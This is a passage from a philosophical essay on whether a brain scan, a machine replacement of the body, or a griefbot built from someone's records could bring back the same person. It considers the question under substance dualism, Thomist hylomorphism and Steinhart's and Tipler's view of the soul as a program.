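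Nobody can make such a scan today. To map a brain's wiring, researchers chemically preserve the brain after death, slice it and image every slice. The largest complete map by number of neurons, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe in *A connectomics milestone*, covers the more than 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. A human brain has 86 billion. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the largest comparable map of human tissue at about one cubic millimetre, in which people had fully checked 104 neurons. Even a complete map would give only the number of connections between neurons and not their exact strengths or delays, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain steering a simulated body towards food, and according to Carboncopies,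 Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. But Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that learning and hormonal changes are largely missing, and Mineault says that nobody has uploaded flies. Stanford University is planning a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) says that researchers will train it on imaging data from roughly 100 people, so it won't be a copy of any one of them.

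### The missing difference

A substance dualist can say how the two projects would differ. Even if the societies did exactly the same things, one machine could have Wittgenstein's soul while the other didn't. Swinburne used his divided-brain case to argue for this sort of further fact. Such a fact would distinguish the man from a replica, but neither society could tell from its machine's memories which one it had.

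The answer also leaves open whether the Austrians should expect Wittgenstein. That depends on how a soul comes to be in one place and not another, which dualism alone doesn't explain. There are at least four possibilities.

| What happens | Is it Wittgenstein? | Did copying bring this about? | If two machines run |
|---|---|---|---|
| God, or some other cause, joins his soul to the machine | Yes | No, copying supplied only his memories | At most one is Wittgenstein |
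| A fixed law sends his soul to whatever continues his mental life | Yes | Yes, given the law | One is, or neither, depending on the law |
| The machine generates a new soul | No, it is somebody new | Yes, copying produced a new person with his memories | There are two new people |
| The machine has no soul | No, nobody is there | Copying produced only a machine that talks like him | There are two such machines |

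### If God sends the soul

In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) points out that a dualist can consistently believe that a computer might have a soul, but not that it got one because somebody scanned a human brain. "Perhaps God implants souls in humans and computers," Walker suggests.

If God joined Wittgenstein's soul to the Austrians' machine, they would have Wittgenstein. The copying would have given him his memories, but God's act would have brought him back.

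Walker says that on a dualist view, technicians would have to scan the soul as well as the brain. But if two souls can be exactly alike, as Swinburne believes, the technicians would still need Wittgenstein's soul itself to rebuild him, even if they had a perfect scan of it.

If there were two machines, God could join the soul to either one, and the other would have a different soul or none. The machines would not have to differ in any other way, because God can choose between two things that are exactly alike.

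Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, thinks that we could survive uploading, but that a substance dualist should deny it. He imagines that technicians slice up his brain, scan it and run the scan on a computer. Later, other technicians put every atom of his brain back where it was and return it to his body. A man wakes up who remembers nothing since the operation. If Brown's soul had gone to the computer, Brown sees two possibilities:

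- His soul has come back to his body. But it has been thinking in the computer all this time, so it should remember being there, and nothing in the rebuilt brain records those memories.
- His soul is still in the computer. Then the man who has just woken up in Brown's body, with Brown's brain and all his memories, is somebody else.

Brown finds both unacceptable and concludes that the dualist had better say that the soul never went to the computer.

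The objection to a returning soul is weak. Dualists already have to explain why a blow to the head can make someone forget a week of her life, and they usually say that the soul relies on the brain for its memories. A soul that returned to a brain with no record of its time in the computer would have forgotten that time in the same way. The alternative is harder to accept, but Swinburne already thinks that someone could wake up with half of Alexandra's brain, remember her childhood and not be Alexandra. So Brown has shown only that a dualist who expects scans to move souls has to make awkward choices, which she could avoid by expecting the soul to stay where it was. He hasn't shown that dualism and uploading are inconsistent.

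Brown also remarks that uploading would pull you out of heaven if you were already there. Someone who believes in heaven might reply that God doesn't have to cooperate. But then the Austrians can't rely on the procedure, however good their scan is.

### If a law sends the soul

A dualist might prefer a theory that doesn't depend on a separate decision by God in each case. On one such theory, it is a law of nature that a soul goes wherever its mental life continues. If Wittgenstein's memories and character started up again in a machine, his soul would go there too. Copying would then bring him back, but only because of that law, and the British could not make a replica without moving his soul.

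Such a law would need exceptions. If someone had scanned Wittgenstein harmlessly in 1950 and run the scan that afternoon, he would presumably have stayed in his own body, so the law must allow a soul to leave only when its brain has stopped working. Brown raises another difficulty, which he calls "dancing souls". Someone could switch an upload off and on, or replace it with a copy of somebody else's mind, and a different soul would have to attach itself to the same hardware each time. If the machine stayed off for centuries, the soul would have to wait. That shouldn't trouble a dualist who believes in an afterlife, since she already thinks the dead can exist for centuries without bodies, but it is harder to believe that anyone operating the computer could attach and detach souls at will.

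The law also has to cover the case where both societies start their machines at the same moment. The soul might go to neither machine, but then whether Wittgenstein wakes up in Vienna would depend on what happens in London, which was the trouble with the non-branching rule. Or it might go to one of them at random, much as physics gives only the odds that an atom will decay in the next hour. A dualist can make sense of this better than a believer in psychological continuity can, because she believes in a soul that could go to either machine. But one of the machines would still have all of Wittgenstein's memories without being Wittgenstein.

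A bolder dualist could say that Wittgenstein's soul uses both machines, making him one man with two bodies. If everything in a soul's consciousness is present to it together, as Swinburne thinks, he would hear people in London and Vienna at once. Yet the machine in London couldn't repeat what somebody had just said in Vienna, because no signal passes between them. This objection isn't decisive, since split-brain patients show that people may fail to report what they have taken in. But a dualist would still need a better reason to believe that one soul uses both machines than a wish to keep the law simple.

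In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Cutter argues for a more modest connection between machines and souls. He conjectures that a physical system gets a soul whenever it is "fit to possess" one, roughly meaning that its structure lets it cooperate with what the soul does. He thinks that if substance dualism is true of human beings and we eventually create artificial general intelligence, we should have at least a middling credence that some future AI systems will have souls. This would give the Austrians some reason to expect their machine to have a soul, but no reason to expect that soul to be Wittgenstein's. When Wittgenstein was born, his body was presumably fit to possess a soul too, and few people infer that it received the soul of someone who had died.

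### If the machine makes its own soul

Emergent dualists such as Hasker think a working brain generates the soul. If they are right, a computer that did the same work might generate one too. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because generating a soul might depend on the chemistry of nerve cells and not only on how they are organised.

If the machine did generate a soul, it would not be Wittgenstein's. Hasker holds that a soul could not have had a different origin, and Wittgenstein's soul came from a brain that began growing in the nineteenth century. The Austrians would have a new person who sincerely believed he was Wittgenstein. The British would have the replica they wanted, but they might reconsider interrogating him, because he would suffer just as much as the original. Two machines would generate two new people, neither of them Wittgenstein, so nobody would have to decide which was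 the original.

This doesn't show that Wittgenstein's own soul could never be in a machine. On Hasker's theory a soul needs its brain to exist, so Wittgenstein's presumably ceased to exist in 1951. But if God had kept it in existence, he could perhaps join it to the machine. The machine might then have two souls, Wittgenstein's and the one it had generated. Olson sees a similar problem for uploading in general. If programming a computer can make the computer itself conscious, then moving a person into it would leave two conscious beings there who both seemed to remember the same past, one of them wrongly. Neither could know which he was, and Olson considers this absurd.

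An emergent dualist could avoid having two souls in one machine by saying that the machine would sustain the soul it received and not generate another. She already believes something like this about the brain, which keeps sustaining the same soul while its matter changes. For the same reason, she could allow that a soul would survive if surgeons slowly replaced a living brain with silicon. Brown grants that this is the easiest kind of uploading for a dualist to accept, since there is no clear moment of death and no separate copy. He objects that it differs from a destructive scan only in speed and method. But the method matters if a soul depends on the brain that sustains it. Slow replacement never leaves the soul without a working brain, whereas Wittgenstein's brain stopped working long before the scan.

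### If the machine has no soul

If only souls can think and the machine has none, then running the scan produces neither Wittgenstein nor a replica of his mind. The machine would answer questions without understanding them. This might suit the British, who would get their answers without traumatising anyone.

The quality of the machine's answers depends on what souls do. Brown supposes that an upload without a soul would talk just like the original, even about its own feelings. But substance dualists usually think that the soul acts on the brain. On this view, when Wittgenstein thought of an objection and wrote it down, something in his soul helped to move his hand, so a scan of his brain leaves out part of what produced his philosophy. The scan might capture enough of the effects of his past thinking for the machine to answer familiar questions, but the machine should go wrong somewhere,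 perhaps when someone on the British committee asks about a problem he had never considered.

An upload that handled new problems as well as Wittgenstein did would therefore be evidence against holding both that thinking like his requires a soul and that the upload lacks one. A dualist could respond by saying that the upload has a soul, as Cutter might, or that souls contribute less to thinking than she had supposed. The upload's performance could be evidence about whether it had a soul, but it would not show that the soul was Wittgenstein's.

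### What would rule out every copy

In *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, Brenner (2024) examines several views of what an uploaded person would be, including an immaterial soul, a computer, a pattern and a simulated object, and finds problems with each. Brenner also doubts that copying someone's mental states to a computer could move her there, whatever kind of thing she was before the copying.

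A dualist has good reason to share that doubt. A machine could have Wittgenstein's memories without his soul, and even if God or a law of nature sent his soul to it, copying alone would not have been enough. So substance dualism implies the insufficiency claim, whether or not machines can think.

The impossibility claim doesn't follow in the same way. If *w* is Wittgenstein and C(*w*, *y*) again means that *y* comes from copying his memories, a dualist can put the claim in terms of his soul:

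not ◇∃*y* (C(*w*, *y*) and *y* has *w*'s soul)

The definition of substance dualism doesn't rule out Wittgenstein's soul being joined to a body rebuilt from a scan, so a dualist who thinks this is impossible needs a further premise about what a soul can be joined to.

The obvious premise is that no machine can have a human soul. Even if that is true, the societies could still use the scan to build a living brain out of new cells. To exclude that copy as well, a dualist would have to say that a soul can never have a second body. Many dualists would be reluctant to say this, since they hope that God will give the dead new bodies. The claim also fits badly with the idea that the soul uses a body as a person uses clothes. If the connection is that loose, there is little reason to think that a soul could never use a body made from a scan.

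An emergent dualist has a more useful premise, which is that a soul can't exist without the particular brain that generated it. If so, no copy made after Wittgenstein's death could be Wittgenstein, whether it was a machine or a man. But this premise would also rule out any life after death in which God preserved Wittgenstein's soul without that brain, so a dualist who believes in such a life can't use it.

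A religious dualist might doubt that God would return Wittgenstein to Vienna to attract tourists. That supports the claim that no copy *will* be Wittgenstein, which is weaker than the claim that none *could* be. The weaker claim might be enough for the dead woman's daughter when she decides whether to treat the machine as her mother. To claim that her mother's soul could not be in a machine, she would need to explain what a soul does in a body and why a machine couldn't take the body's place. Hylomorphists, who think the soul is what makes flesh a living human being, have more to say about this than substance dualists do.

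## A body replaced by machinery, and what hylomorphism rules out

Aquinas thought that the soul makes matter a living human body. For a hylomorphist who agrees, whether a person could exist in a machine depends on whether that person's soul could make metal and silicon, like flesh, into a living human body.

Suppose surgeons move a woman's thinking brain into another human body. Over the following years, they replace that body's organs with machinery, one at a time, until nothing organic remains. Technicians then scan the machinery and run the scan as a program on an ordinary computer. At every stage, somebody remembers the woman's life and claims it as their own. Aquinas's followers already disagree about the first operation.

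### The unfinished theorem

Toner describes a patient who is thinking about the Pythagorean theorem when surgeons remove her cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. Her old body lies on the operating table, still breathing and pumping blood. Her train of thought continues in the detached cerebrum and ends after the surgeons have put the cerebrum into another body. Somebody then wakes up in that body with her whole personality.

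Many people would say the patient has woken up in the new body. An animalist can't easily agree, because the organism the patient used to be is still on the table. A follower of Locke can agree, but has to deny that the patient was ever an animal, and then explain how a person and an animal could be two things in the same place.

*A hylomorphic account of thought experiments concerning personal identity* (Hershenov, 2008) offers hylomorphists a way to avoid both problems. A woman can be a professor and a mother without being two people, and she could stop being a professor without ceasing to exist. Hershenov thinks that being an animal is like this too. The patient starts as an animal, shrinks until she consists only of a cerebrum, and grows again when she gets a new body. She exists throughout, although she isn't an animal while she is only a cerebrum.

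Hershenov isn't a hylomorphist, but he thinks hylomorphists should say this because, on their theory, the soul gives a human being the power to reason and choose freely, and in this operation those powers seem to go with the cerebrum. In a later paper, *Soulless organisms?*, he argues that hylomorphism fits what most people believe about both cerebrum transplants and irreversible comas, although it conflicts with some plausible assumptions in biology.

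Toner thinks the soul stays with the patient's body. In his account, the cerebrum takes on a lesser form when it leaves the patient's head, one that lets it do some of a cerebrum's work, badly. Once it is inside the new body, the recipient's soul organises it and uses it to think. So the recipient would wake up with the patient's memories but would be the same man as before, with a new cerebrum, and the patient would still be on the table, unconscious.

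He also argues that the story about the theorem assumes what Hershenov needs to prove. Grasping something about all right-angled triangles is an act of understanding, and Aquinas thinks only something with a rational soul can understand. Anyone who imagines the detached cerebrum finishing the proof has already imagined that the soul went with it. Toner allows that the cerebrum might have some kind of mental life, though he expects it would be in "terrible darkness and confusion" without any senses. But a mental life wouldn't be enough to make it a person, since dogs have one and aren't persons.

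This is a fair reply to Hershenov, but an experiment could challenge Toner's position. Suppose somebody attached electrodes to a detached cerebrum and it produced a new proof. Toner grants that a hylomorphist who accepts that a detached cerebrum can think like this should say that the person has gone with it. He could deny that the cerebrum was thinking, on the grounds that producing a proof doesn't show understanding. But then it would be hard to say why we credit any living mathematician with understanding.

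Toner also appeals to cases like Alexandra's, in which a divided cerebrum takes one personality into two bodies. A human soul can't go to both, so finding the patient's personality in a body doesn't guarantee that her soul is there. But it can still be good evidence of her soul, just as smoke is good evidence of fire without guaranteeing it. Toner's argument shows only that Hershenov's evidence could mislead us.

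Toner points out that Hershenov's view also has odd consequences for biology. If surgeons gave a parrot a new brain, it would still be the same parrot, since a parrot's soul gives it no power of reason that might make it go with its old brain. The same operation on human beings would create a new animal on the table and destroy the animal that received the cerebrum. Toner doesn't think this refutes Hershenov, but he mentions it because Hershenov had accused the other side of having a strange idea of what an animal is.

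A hylomorphist could also say that the patient goes where her cerebrum goes and remains an animal throughout. People survive the loss of their limbs, and Rooney, in *Hylomorphism and Persons in Odd Situations* (2025), suggests that losing everything except the cerebrum might be an extreme amputation. How much of the brain the surgeons take may matter. Pruss argues in *Animalism and Brains* that a human animal could plausibly survive as a whole brain, but he finds the case for survival as the upper brain alone much weaker. A whole brain includes the brainstem, which coordinates breathing and other vital functions.

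Rooney doesn't try to settle whether the thinking cerebrum or the breathing body is the patient. A flatworm cut in half can become two worms, and perhaps an adult human being can divide this way too, in which case the operation makes a new person. He is more confident that both would be human beings and that killing either would be wrong.

Toner and Rooney agree that having someone's memories isn't enough to be that person. In Toner's version, the recipient gets the tissue that stored the patient's memories, not just a record of them, and he still isn't the patient. Hershenov disagrees about where the patient goes, but only because he thinks the soul goes with the thinking organ, which a scan doesn't move.

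### Hands of flesh and hands of plastic

If the woman survives the first operation and surgeons then begin to replace her organs, the material they use matters. Tollefsen (2016) observes that a donor's hand can become the patient's own, because her body can take the living tissue into its own life. He reports that Thomists tend to think a plastic and metal hand never becomes part of anyone in this way. On this view, someone who gets such a hand has a very good tool in place of a lost body part.

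On this view, the surgeons are removing the woman's body, not replacing it, and surrounding what is left with equipment. After each operation she is still the same woman, but there is less of her. When they remove the last living tissue, her soul has nothing left to organise and she is dead, even if the machinery finishes the sentence she had begun.

Many people would find this hard to believe. In *Animalism with Psychology*, Francescotti (2021) finds it intuitively compelling that we could survive the gradual replacement of organic parts by inorganic ones, and develops a version of animalism that allows for it. Chalmers's argument about Dave similarly assumes that if each small step is harmless, all of them together must be. But a farmer who sells one acre a month still has a farm after almost every sale, and eventually he has none. If each operation removes some of the woman, a long series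 of harmless steps can kill her.

It is harder to say when the woman would die. Skrzypek discusses a case from Olson in which surgeons gradually replace the organic parts of a brainstem with inorganic substitutes, without interrupting the life processes it controls. Olson thinks that no animal could survive the complete replacement, so the animal must die at some point, but its vital functions never stop and nothing seems to mark the moment. A Thomist can say that the presence of the soul settles the matter, as it does in Skrzypek's cases of division, but can't tell at what point in the surgery the soul is gone. The Thomist doesn't have to say that the woman lasts until the final cell is replaced, since surgeons can keep a heart beating outside the body and nobody thinks the heart is a person.

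Tooth enamel also makes the distinction between flesh and plastic less clear. Like a plastic hand, it contains no living cells and doesn't grow, heal or draw nourishment from the blood, yet we count our teeth as parts of us. A Thomist could answer that the body made the enamel itself. In that case, the objection to the plastic hand is partly about where it came from, and it might not apply to artificial tissue that a body had learned to build.

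Rooney has a more precise test for whether something can become part of a living body. He thinks it must stop being a thing in its own right and take its nature from the whole. An oxygen atom can do this by becoming part of a molecule in someone's blood. A radium atom can't, because it isn't the kind of thing that could belong to such a molecule. Rooney thinks that what can be part of a human being is largely a scientific question. Silicon may well fail his test, but the general theory of matter and form doesn't imply that it does.

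### A woman of metal

Hershenov's view, by contrast, implies that the woman can survive even when her body becomes entirely machinery. On this view, being an animal is only a phase, like being a teenager. When she loses her last organic part, she stops being an animal, but the same human being continues with the same soul. Hershenov offers this as an advantage of hylomorphism because it explains, without treating the person and the animal as two things, why people think they could survive such a change.

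*Personal identity and Purgatory* (2006), by Hershenov and Koch-Hershenov, gives some hylomorphists a further reason to agree. It explores the idea that a human being could exist between death and resurrection with a soul as her only part. Anyone who accepts this can't also hold that a human being needs living tissue to exist. Toner's argument that nothing can have just one part counts against the existence of a person whose only part is a soul, but not against that of a woman with a soul and a metal body.

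This doesn't show that her soul would be in the metal, however. If she can exist without a body, she might leave when the last living tissue goes, while the machine keeps talking. The best reason to think her soul was still organising the machinery would be that her thinking had never stopped. But we would need to know whether the machinery was thinking or only behaving as she would have, and that is the same question that divided Toner and Hershenov over the cerebrum.

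Hershenov also argues from Aquinas's claim that people will not eat, drink, sleep or reproduce after the resurrection. A biologist would probably say that animals must be capable of these things. If that's right, risen people won't be animals, so being an animal isn't essential to any of us.

Toner replies that Aristotle and Aquinas define an animal by its ability to sense, not to eat. Aristotle does say that the senses can't exist without the power of nourishment, but he adds "in mortal beings at least", and risen people won't be mortal. They will see, move about and think, which is enough to make them animals.

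His reply saves the definition of a human being as a rational animal but makes it less useful for ruling out machines. If some animals never eat, running on a battery isn't enough to stop the woman's metal body from being an animal. To exclude it, a Thomist has to say that metal can't sense anything, and that a camera registers light without anyone seeing. That may be true of a camera on a shelf, but the question is whether it would also be true of a camera in a body that a human soul organised.

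### These muscles and these bones

Aquinas says more about what a human body must consist of in book IV, chapter 84 of the *Summa contra gentiles*, which Rickaby translated in abridged form in *Of God and His Creatures*. Some Christians had inferred from Paul's phrase "a spiritual body" that the dead would rise without flesh and blood. Aquinas calls this a "manifest error". He argues that the risen Christ invited his disciples to touch him, telling them that a spirit doesn't have flesh and bones, and that other people will rise as Christ did.

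Aquinas adds two philosophical arguments. First, for numerically the same man to rise, his essential parts must be numerically the same, so he must have "these muscles and these bones" of which he now consists. Second, whoever rises must be an animal to be a man.

The first of these arguments seems to exclude a metal woman, since she has no muscles or bones. But Aquinas can't mean that every muscle and bone is essential, because people survive without particular ones, and a man with a titanium hip is still the same man. Aquinas also allows that the matter of a body changes throughout life and that God supplies whatever is missing at the resurrection. He must mean that a human being needs flesh and bone of some kind. He takes this for granted in the chapter because he was answering people who thought bodies would become spirit, and nobody had yet suggested replacing them with machinery.

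Survivalists think that a dead person exists without muscles or bones while she waits for the resurrection, so they can't take the chapter to mean that nobody could exist without them. They could still take it to mean that nobody has *risen* without them. Corruptionists can read Aquinas literally. If a human being exists only when her soul is organising flesh, a woman with no flesh left has ceased to exist, whatever her soul is doing.

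### Why a computer has no soul of its own

The program is further from a human body than the metal woman is, and Thomists have a more general argument against it:

1. A human being is a single substance, with a rational soul as its form.
2. No substance has other substances as parts.
3. The parts of a computer keep their own natures when somebody assembles them.
4. So a computer is a collection of substances and not a single one.
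5. So no soul is the form of a computer, and no human being is one.

A program is no better a candidate for being a person than the computer that runs it. It is either a set of instructions or a machine's activity in following them, and neither is a thing made of matter and form.

Toner and Rooney both defend the second step. Toner says that anything made up of smaller substances would be an aggregate. He even denies that a living animal contains actual carbon atoms. In his view, the animal has the properties we associate with carbon, but the atoms are present only "virtually". Their powers remain and they could be recovered, but they aren't things in their own right.

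This makes the third step harder to defend. A carbon atom in a cat behaves much as it would in a test tube. If the atom can lose its own nature in the cat without a chemist being able to tell, it isn't obvious how anyone knows that the silicon in a computer has kept its nature. A Thomist will say we have to look at the whole. A kitten grows, heals and feeds itself, whereas people have to build and repair a computer, and its memory chips work just as well in another machine. This is a sensible way to distinguish cats from today's computers, but it isn't decisive. A kidney can also work in another body, and Thomists conclude only that the second body has taken it over.

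Suppose God made the woman's soul the form of the computer. Given the second step, the chips would stop being separate things, much as food does when it becomes part of whoever eats it. The result would no longer be a computer, though it might still look like one and run on electricity. So the thing on the desk could be the woman even if no computer is a human being.

To exclude this, a Thomist has to say that a human soul could not organise such matter at all. There is a good reason to think so: a soul that gives a human being sight and touch may need the sort of matter that eyes and skin consist of, just as nobody can make a saw out of wool, however carefully they cut it. God could change the computer into flesh, but that would give the woman an ordinary human body. He could also let her soul control the computer from outside, but the computer would then be her tool.

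If the idea of a silicon human being is contradictory, Aquinas wouldn't regard God's inability to make one as a limit on God's power. On Nevitt's reading, the idea of a human being without matter is contradictory. If the definition of a human being includes flesh too, a silicon human being is impossible in the same way. But if the definition requires only an animal, and an animal is anything that can sense, there is no obvious contradiction. Toner's defence of the risen body suggests this broader definition, while chapter 84 suggests that flesh is required.

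### Switching Robby off

In *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, Pruss tries to show, without relying on any view about flesh, that no robot could be a person. He imagines a robot called Robby and asks whether Robby still exists when somebody turns him off.

There are good reasons to say that Robby still exists while he is off. A vacuum cleaner doesn't vanish when it is off, and a person in a deep sleep is still a person. Robby might also turn himself off for a second to save energy, with a timer to turn him on again, and it would be odd to say that he had stopped existing for that second. It shouldn't matter whether the timer is part of him or an alarm clock that somebody has attached to him with rubber bands.

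But there are also good reasons to say that he doesn't exist. Living things have to be active, and nothing seems to be going on in Robby. His switch might work by pushing out his battery, which is as vital to him as a heart is to us. Someone might reply that his memories are still on a disk. Pruss then imagines that somebody prints the memories on paper and destroys the electronic copy, and a trained monkey later types them back in. It seems clear to Pruss that Robby doesn't exist while there is only a printout, and he sees no important difference between paper and a disk.

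Pruss concludes that we can only settle the question by convention. Whether a person exists is a matter of fact, so Robby isn't a person. He finds the same problem with counting. Two laptops glued together are one computer or two, depending on what we choose to say. Suppose ten computers run the same intelligent program, and an eleventh is set to correct any that strays from the rest. If none ever strays, there is a good case that ten programs are running and also a good case that only one is.

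Parfit thinks such questions can be empty even for persons, so he could accept everything Pruss says about Robby and still call him a person. Thomists can use the argument more easily, because they already believe that such questions always have answers. But Pruss assumes that Robby has no soul. He mentions that one might come into existence when somebody assembles the robot, and asks how likely that is. If Robby did have a soul, there would be a fact about whether it was still there when he was switched off, and the glued laptops would contain as many persons as they had souls. So Pruss gives a hylomorphist a reason to think that a mere artefact isn't a person, but no reason to think that God could not put a soul in one.

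### Catholic teaching on bodies and machines

Official Catholic teaching still describes human beings much as Aquinas did. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence from two Vatican departments, treats the human being as "essentially embodied". It teaches that spirit and matter form a single nature in each person, and rejects the idea that the body is an outer shell around an intangible core. It also denies that AI systems can think, and contrasts their training on data with human intelligence, which develops through experience "in the flesh".

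This supports the view that a program with the woman's memories would not be a human being. Its implications for the metal woman are less clear. The note distinguishes AI from human intelligence partly because AI lacks a physical body, but she has one, along with a lifetime of experience. The note also accepts that the soul goes beyond the material world, but says that the human spirit doesn't normally know things without the body.

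More recently, the International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) described the hope of living for ever through technology as a presumption "both naive and arrogant", and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) discussed transhumanism in its chapter on AI. But people can be arrogant in attempting something possible, so the commission's judgment doesn't show that nobody could succeed.

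### Digital copies and living ones

Unlike the earlier stages, the last stage moves only information. Even if the woman's soul had stayed with her through every earlier operation, none of the matter it organised would pass from the machinery to the program. So a hylomorphist can conclude, without a theory of artefacts, that copying her memories isn't enough for her to survive.

It takes more to show that a digital copy could never be her. Let D(*y*) mean "*y* is a computer or a program running on one". The claim is then:

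not ◇∃*y* (C(*x*, *y*) and D(*y*) and *y* = *x*)

For this, a hylomorphist needs to hold that a human being must be a single living substance, and that nothing can be a single living substance while it is still a computer. If she also wants to exclude the case where God turns the computer into something that only looks like a computer, she has to add that a human soul can organise only flesh. She can cite chapter 84 to show that Aquinas held this, but she will have trouble defending it if she thinks a person can exist as a soul alone.

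None of these premises applies to a copy made of flesh. If the technicians used their scan to grow a living body, it would be the right sort of matter for a human soul. A Thomist would expect it to have a new soul, as a baby's does. But someone who believes in the resurrection can't easily deny that God could give it the dead woman's soul instead.

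## A life rebuilt from its records, and the soul understood as a program

Nobody can scan a brain that has decayed, but most people who die today leave messages, photographs and recordings. Companies already use these to build programs, often called griefbots or deadbots, that talk like the person who died.

*AI ‘resurrections’ test grief’s limits* (Damicog, 2026) describes the 2022 funeral of Marina Smith, a Holocaust educator, where guests asked her questions and seemed to get answers. Before she died, she had recorded replies to hundreds of questions with StoryFile, a system from a company her son co-founded, and the software chose a suitable recording each time. Other systems produce sentences the dead person never said. Reuters reported in September 2025 that a bereaved man had used an old hospital recording to recreate his dead father's voice and generate new messages in it. Some American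 funeral companies now offer an "AI Afterlife", which can draw on diaries, photographs, social media posts, videos and voice recordings.

The Filipino cardinal Pablo Virgilio David asked whether such services preserve the memory of the dead or create an illusion that they never died. He said an avatar is "a machine generating responses from data", not the person who died, and that it could make a mourner refuse to let go. The Federation of Asian Bishops' Conferences, meeting in Macau in October 2026, called on church leaders to set up pastoral safeguards for AI in general.

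These programs have far less to work with than a sufficiently detailed brain scan, which would capture what the woman could remember, whether or not she ever told anyone. Her messages contain only what she wrote down. If she never mentioned the smell of her grandmother's kitchen, a program could not recover it from her emails, though it might generate a false description of the kitchen that her daughter found convincing.

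Different lives can also leave the same records. Suppose the woman had quarrelled with her brother and would have sent him the same polite letters whether or not she had forgiven him. Neither a person nor a program could tell from the letters alone whether she had. Turchin and Chernyakov's list of ways that technology might one day resurrect the dead includes "indirect mind uploading", which means keeping data about a person so that a powerful future AI can reconstruct her. A better AI could infer more from the same letters, but it would still have to guess whether she had forgiven her brother.

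So David is right about today's programs, and few people who hope for uploading would disagree. But his reason would be less persuasive against a program that contained everything about her, because many of those people think a brain also generates responses from data.

### A complete record

Steinhart (2017), in *Digital Afterlives*, imagines a program of this kind. He calls a software portrait of someone's life a digital ghost, and says that a Facebook page is a very primitive one. A perfect ghost would include every detail of a life that matters to who the person was. He argues that such a record is possible:

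1. A human body contains only finitely many bits of information at any moment.
2. It goes through only finitely many changes in a finite time, and a human life is finitely long.
3. So a finite record could include every physical detail of a life.
4. Everything that matters to who a person is lies in her body.
5. So a finite record could include everything that matters to who she is.

The third step shows only that such a record could exist, not that anyone could make it. For example, Julius Caesar had a finite number of hairs when he died, but nobody will ever count them. Steinhart expects technology to make such records possible for people whose lives leave enough data. The fourth step assumes that dualism is false, and Steinhart says that it is. Swinburne, who thinks that two different souls could have exactly the same experiences, would say that even a complete physical record leaves out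 whose life it was.

The raw ghost would be a long series of descriptions of the woman's body. Steinhart thinks we could compress it into a program, which determines how her body responds to things, and a list of everything that happened to it. If *s*ₜ is the state of her body at time *t*, *i*ₜ is the input it receives then, and *P* is the program, we can write his idea as:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*s*ₜ, *i*ₜ)

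Steinhart calls the program a person's soul and the list of inputs her destiny. If a computer starts in the same state and feeds the same inputs to the same program, it produces the same life again. He says she could not tell the second life from the first, and that you might be living a software life now.

An exact rerun would be no use to the woman's daughter. Her mother would marry and die on the same days as before, and never learn that any of it had already happened. The daughter would appear in the rerun only as what her mother had once seen and heard of her. To talk to her mother, she would have to give the program new inputs. Steinhart allows for this, and suggests editing a person's destiny so that the next life goes better. Benjamin Franklin similarly wished for a second edition of his life in which he could correct the faults of the first.

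The quality of the record matters more when the program has to respond to new inputs. Many different programs could produce everything the woman ever said and still differ in what they would say next. A program built from her messages alone might therefore reproduce her whole correspondence and then answer her daughter as a stranger would. A full record of her body would largely avoid this problem, because the structure of a brain determines much of how it would respond to something new.

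### Living again without being the same

Steinhart doesn't claim that the rerun would be the woman. In his example, a scanner kills someone called Fallen, and a computer uses the scan to build a software body called Risen. He says that Risen is only a copy of Fallen and that every copy is distinct from its original, but he questions whether this matters.

He thinks a person is a series of momentary stages, each identical only with itself. On his view, things last by turning into new things, so an ordinary person has no more identity through time than a copy does. "You are not even the same person that you were five minutes ago," he writes. Fallen doesn't survive the scan, but he lives again in Risen, as Hick's dead man does in his replica.

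On this view, no copy could be the woman, but neither could anyone who woke up in her bed the next morning, so the impossibility is not specific to copies. Lewis avoided this result by counting the whole series of stages as the person. Steinhart could accept this way of talking without giving up his view of stages, and it is closer to what her daughter means by "my mother".

Steinhart can still distinguish the machine from the woman on her deathbed. She developed from the bride through biological causes, while the machine would get the same program through a chain of information, which he considers a weaker connection. He thinks this weaker connection is enough for a kind of life after death, and that worrying about a self that stays the same only makes us suffer.

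Steinhart says that the same soul would run in both lives, although the lives would be distinct. Swinburne holds that the machine would be the woman if it had her soul, but Steinhart disagrees because he thinks a soul is a program that can run many times.

### From form to program

Steinhart takes the word "soul" from Aristotle, who said that the soul is the form of the body. The cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler had already made the same connection in 1986. In a passage reproduced in *The Soul as Software?*, a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Eggs, they describe a human being as a program designed to run on a human body and say this has much in common with how Aristotle and Aquinas defined the soul.

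Tipler later explained that a program is a sequence of whole numbers, and that a living human being represents a program without being one, just as the numeral "2" on a page represents the number 2 without being that number. He added that Aquinas's soul needed a body to think and feel, as a program needs a computer to run. Elsewhere Tipler writes that the human soul "is a very complex computer program", and his God is a computer with infinite memory. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, he assumes that thinking is a purely physical process and that personality dies with the brain, but he still argues for a future resurrection.

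The comparison is partly right. Aquinas's soul and a computer program are both what makes a collection of matter work as it does, rather than an extra organ in the body or an extra component of the computer.

But Tipler is wrong about what Aquinas thought a soul could do. Aquinas held that the soul needs a body to see, hear and imagine, but can understand without one, which is why he thought it outlasts the body. A program that isn't running doesn't understand anything. It outlasts a computer only as the number 2 outlasts a chalk numeral wiped off a board. If the woman's soul were a sequence of numbers, it would have existed before she was born, and even if her parents had never met, but Aquinas thought that God creates each human soul.

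### A pattern in God's memory

In *Science and Theology in the Twenty-First Century*, the physicist and Anglican priest John Polkinghorne (2000) also revived the idea of the soul as the form of the body. He points out that we have very few of the atoms we had five years ago, but the pattern in which they are arranged continues. He calls this "almost infinitely complex information-bearing pattern" the soul.

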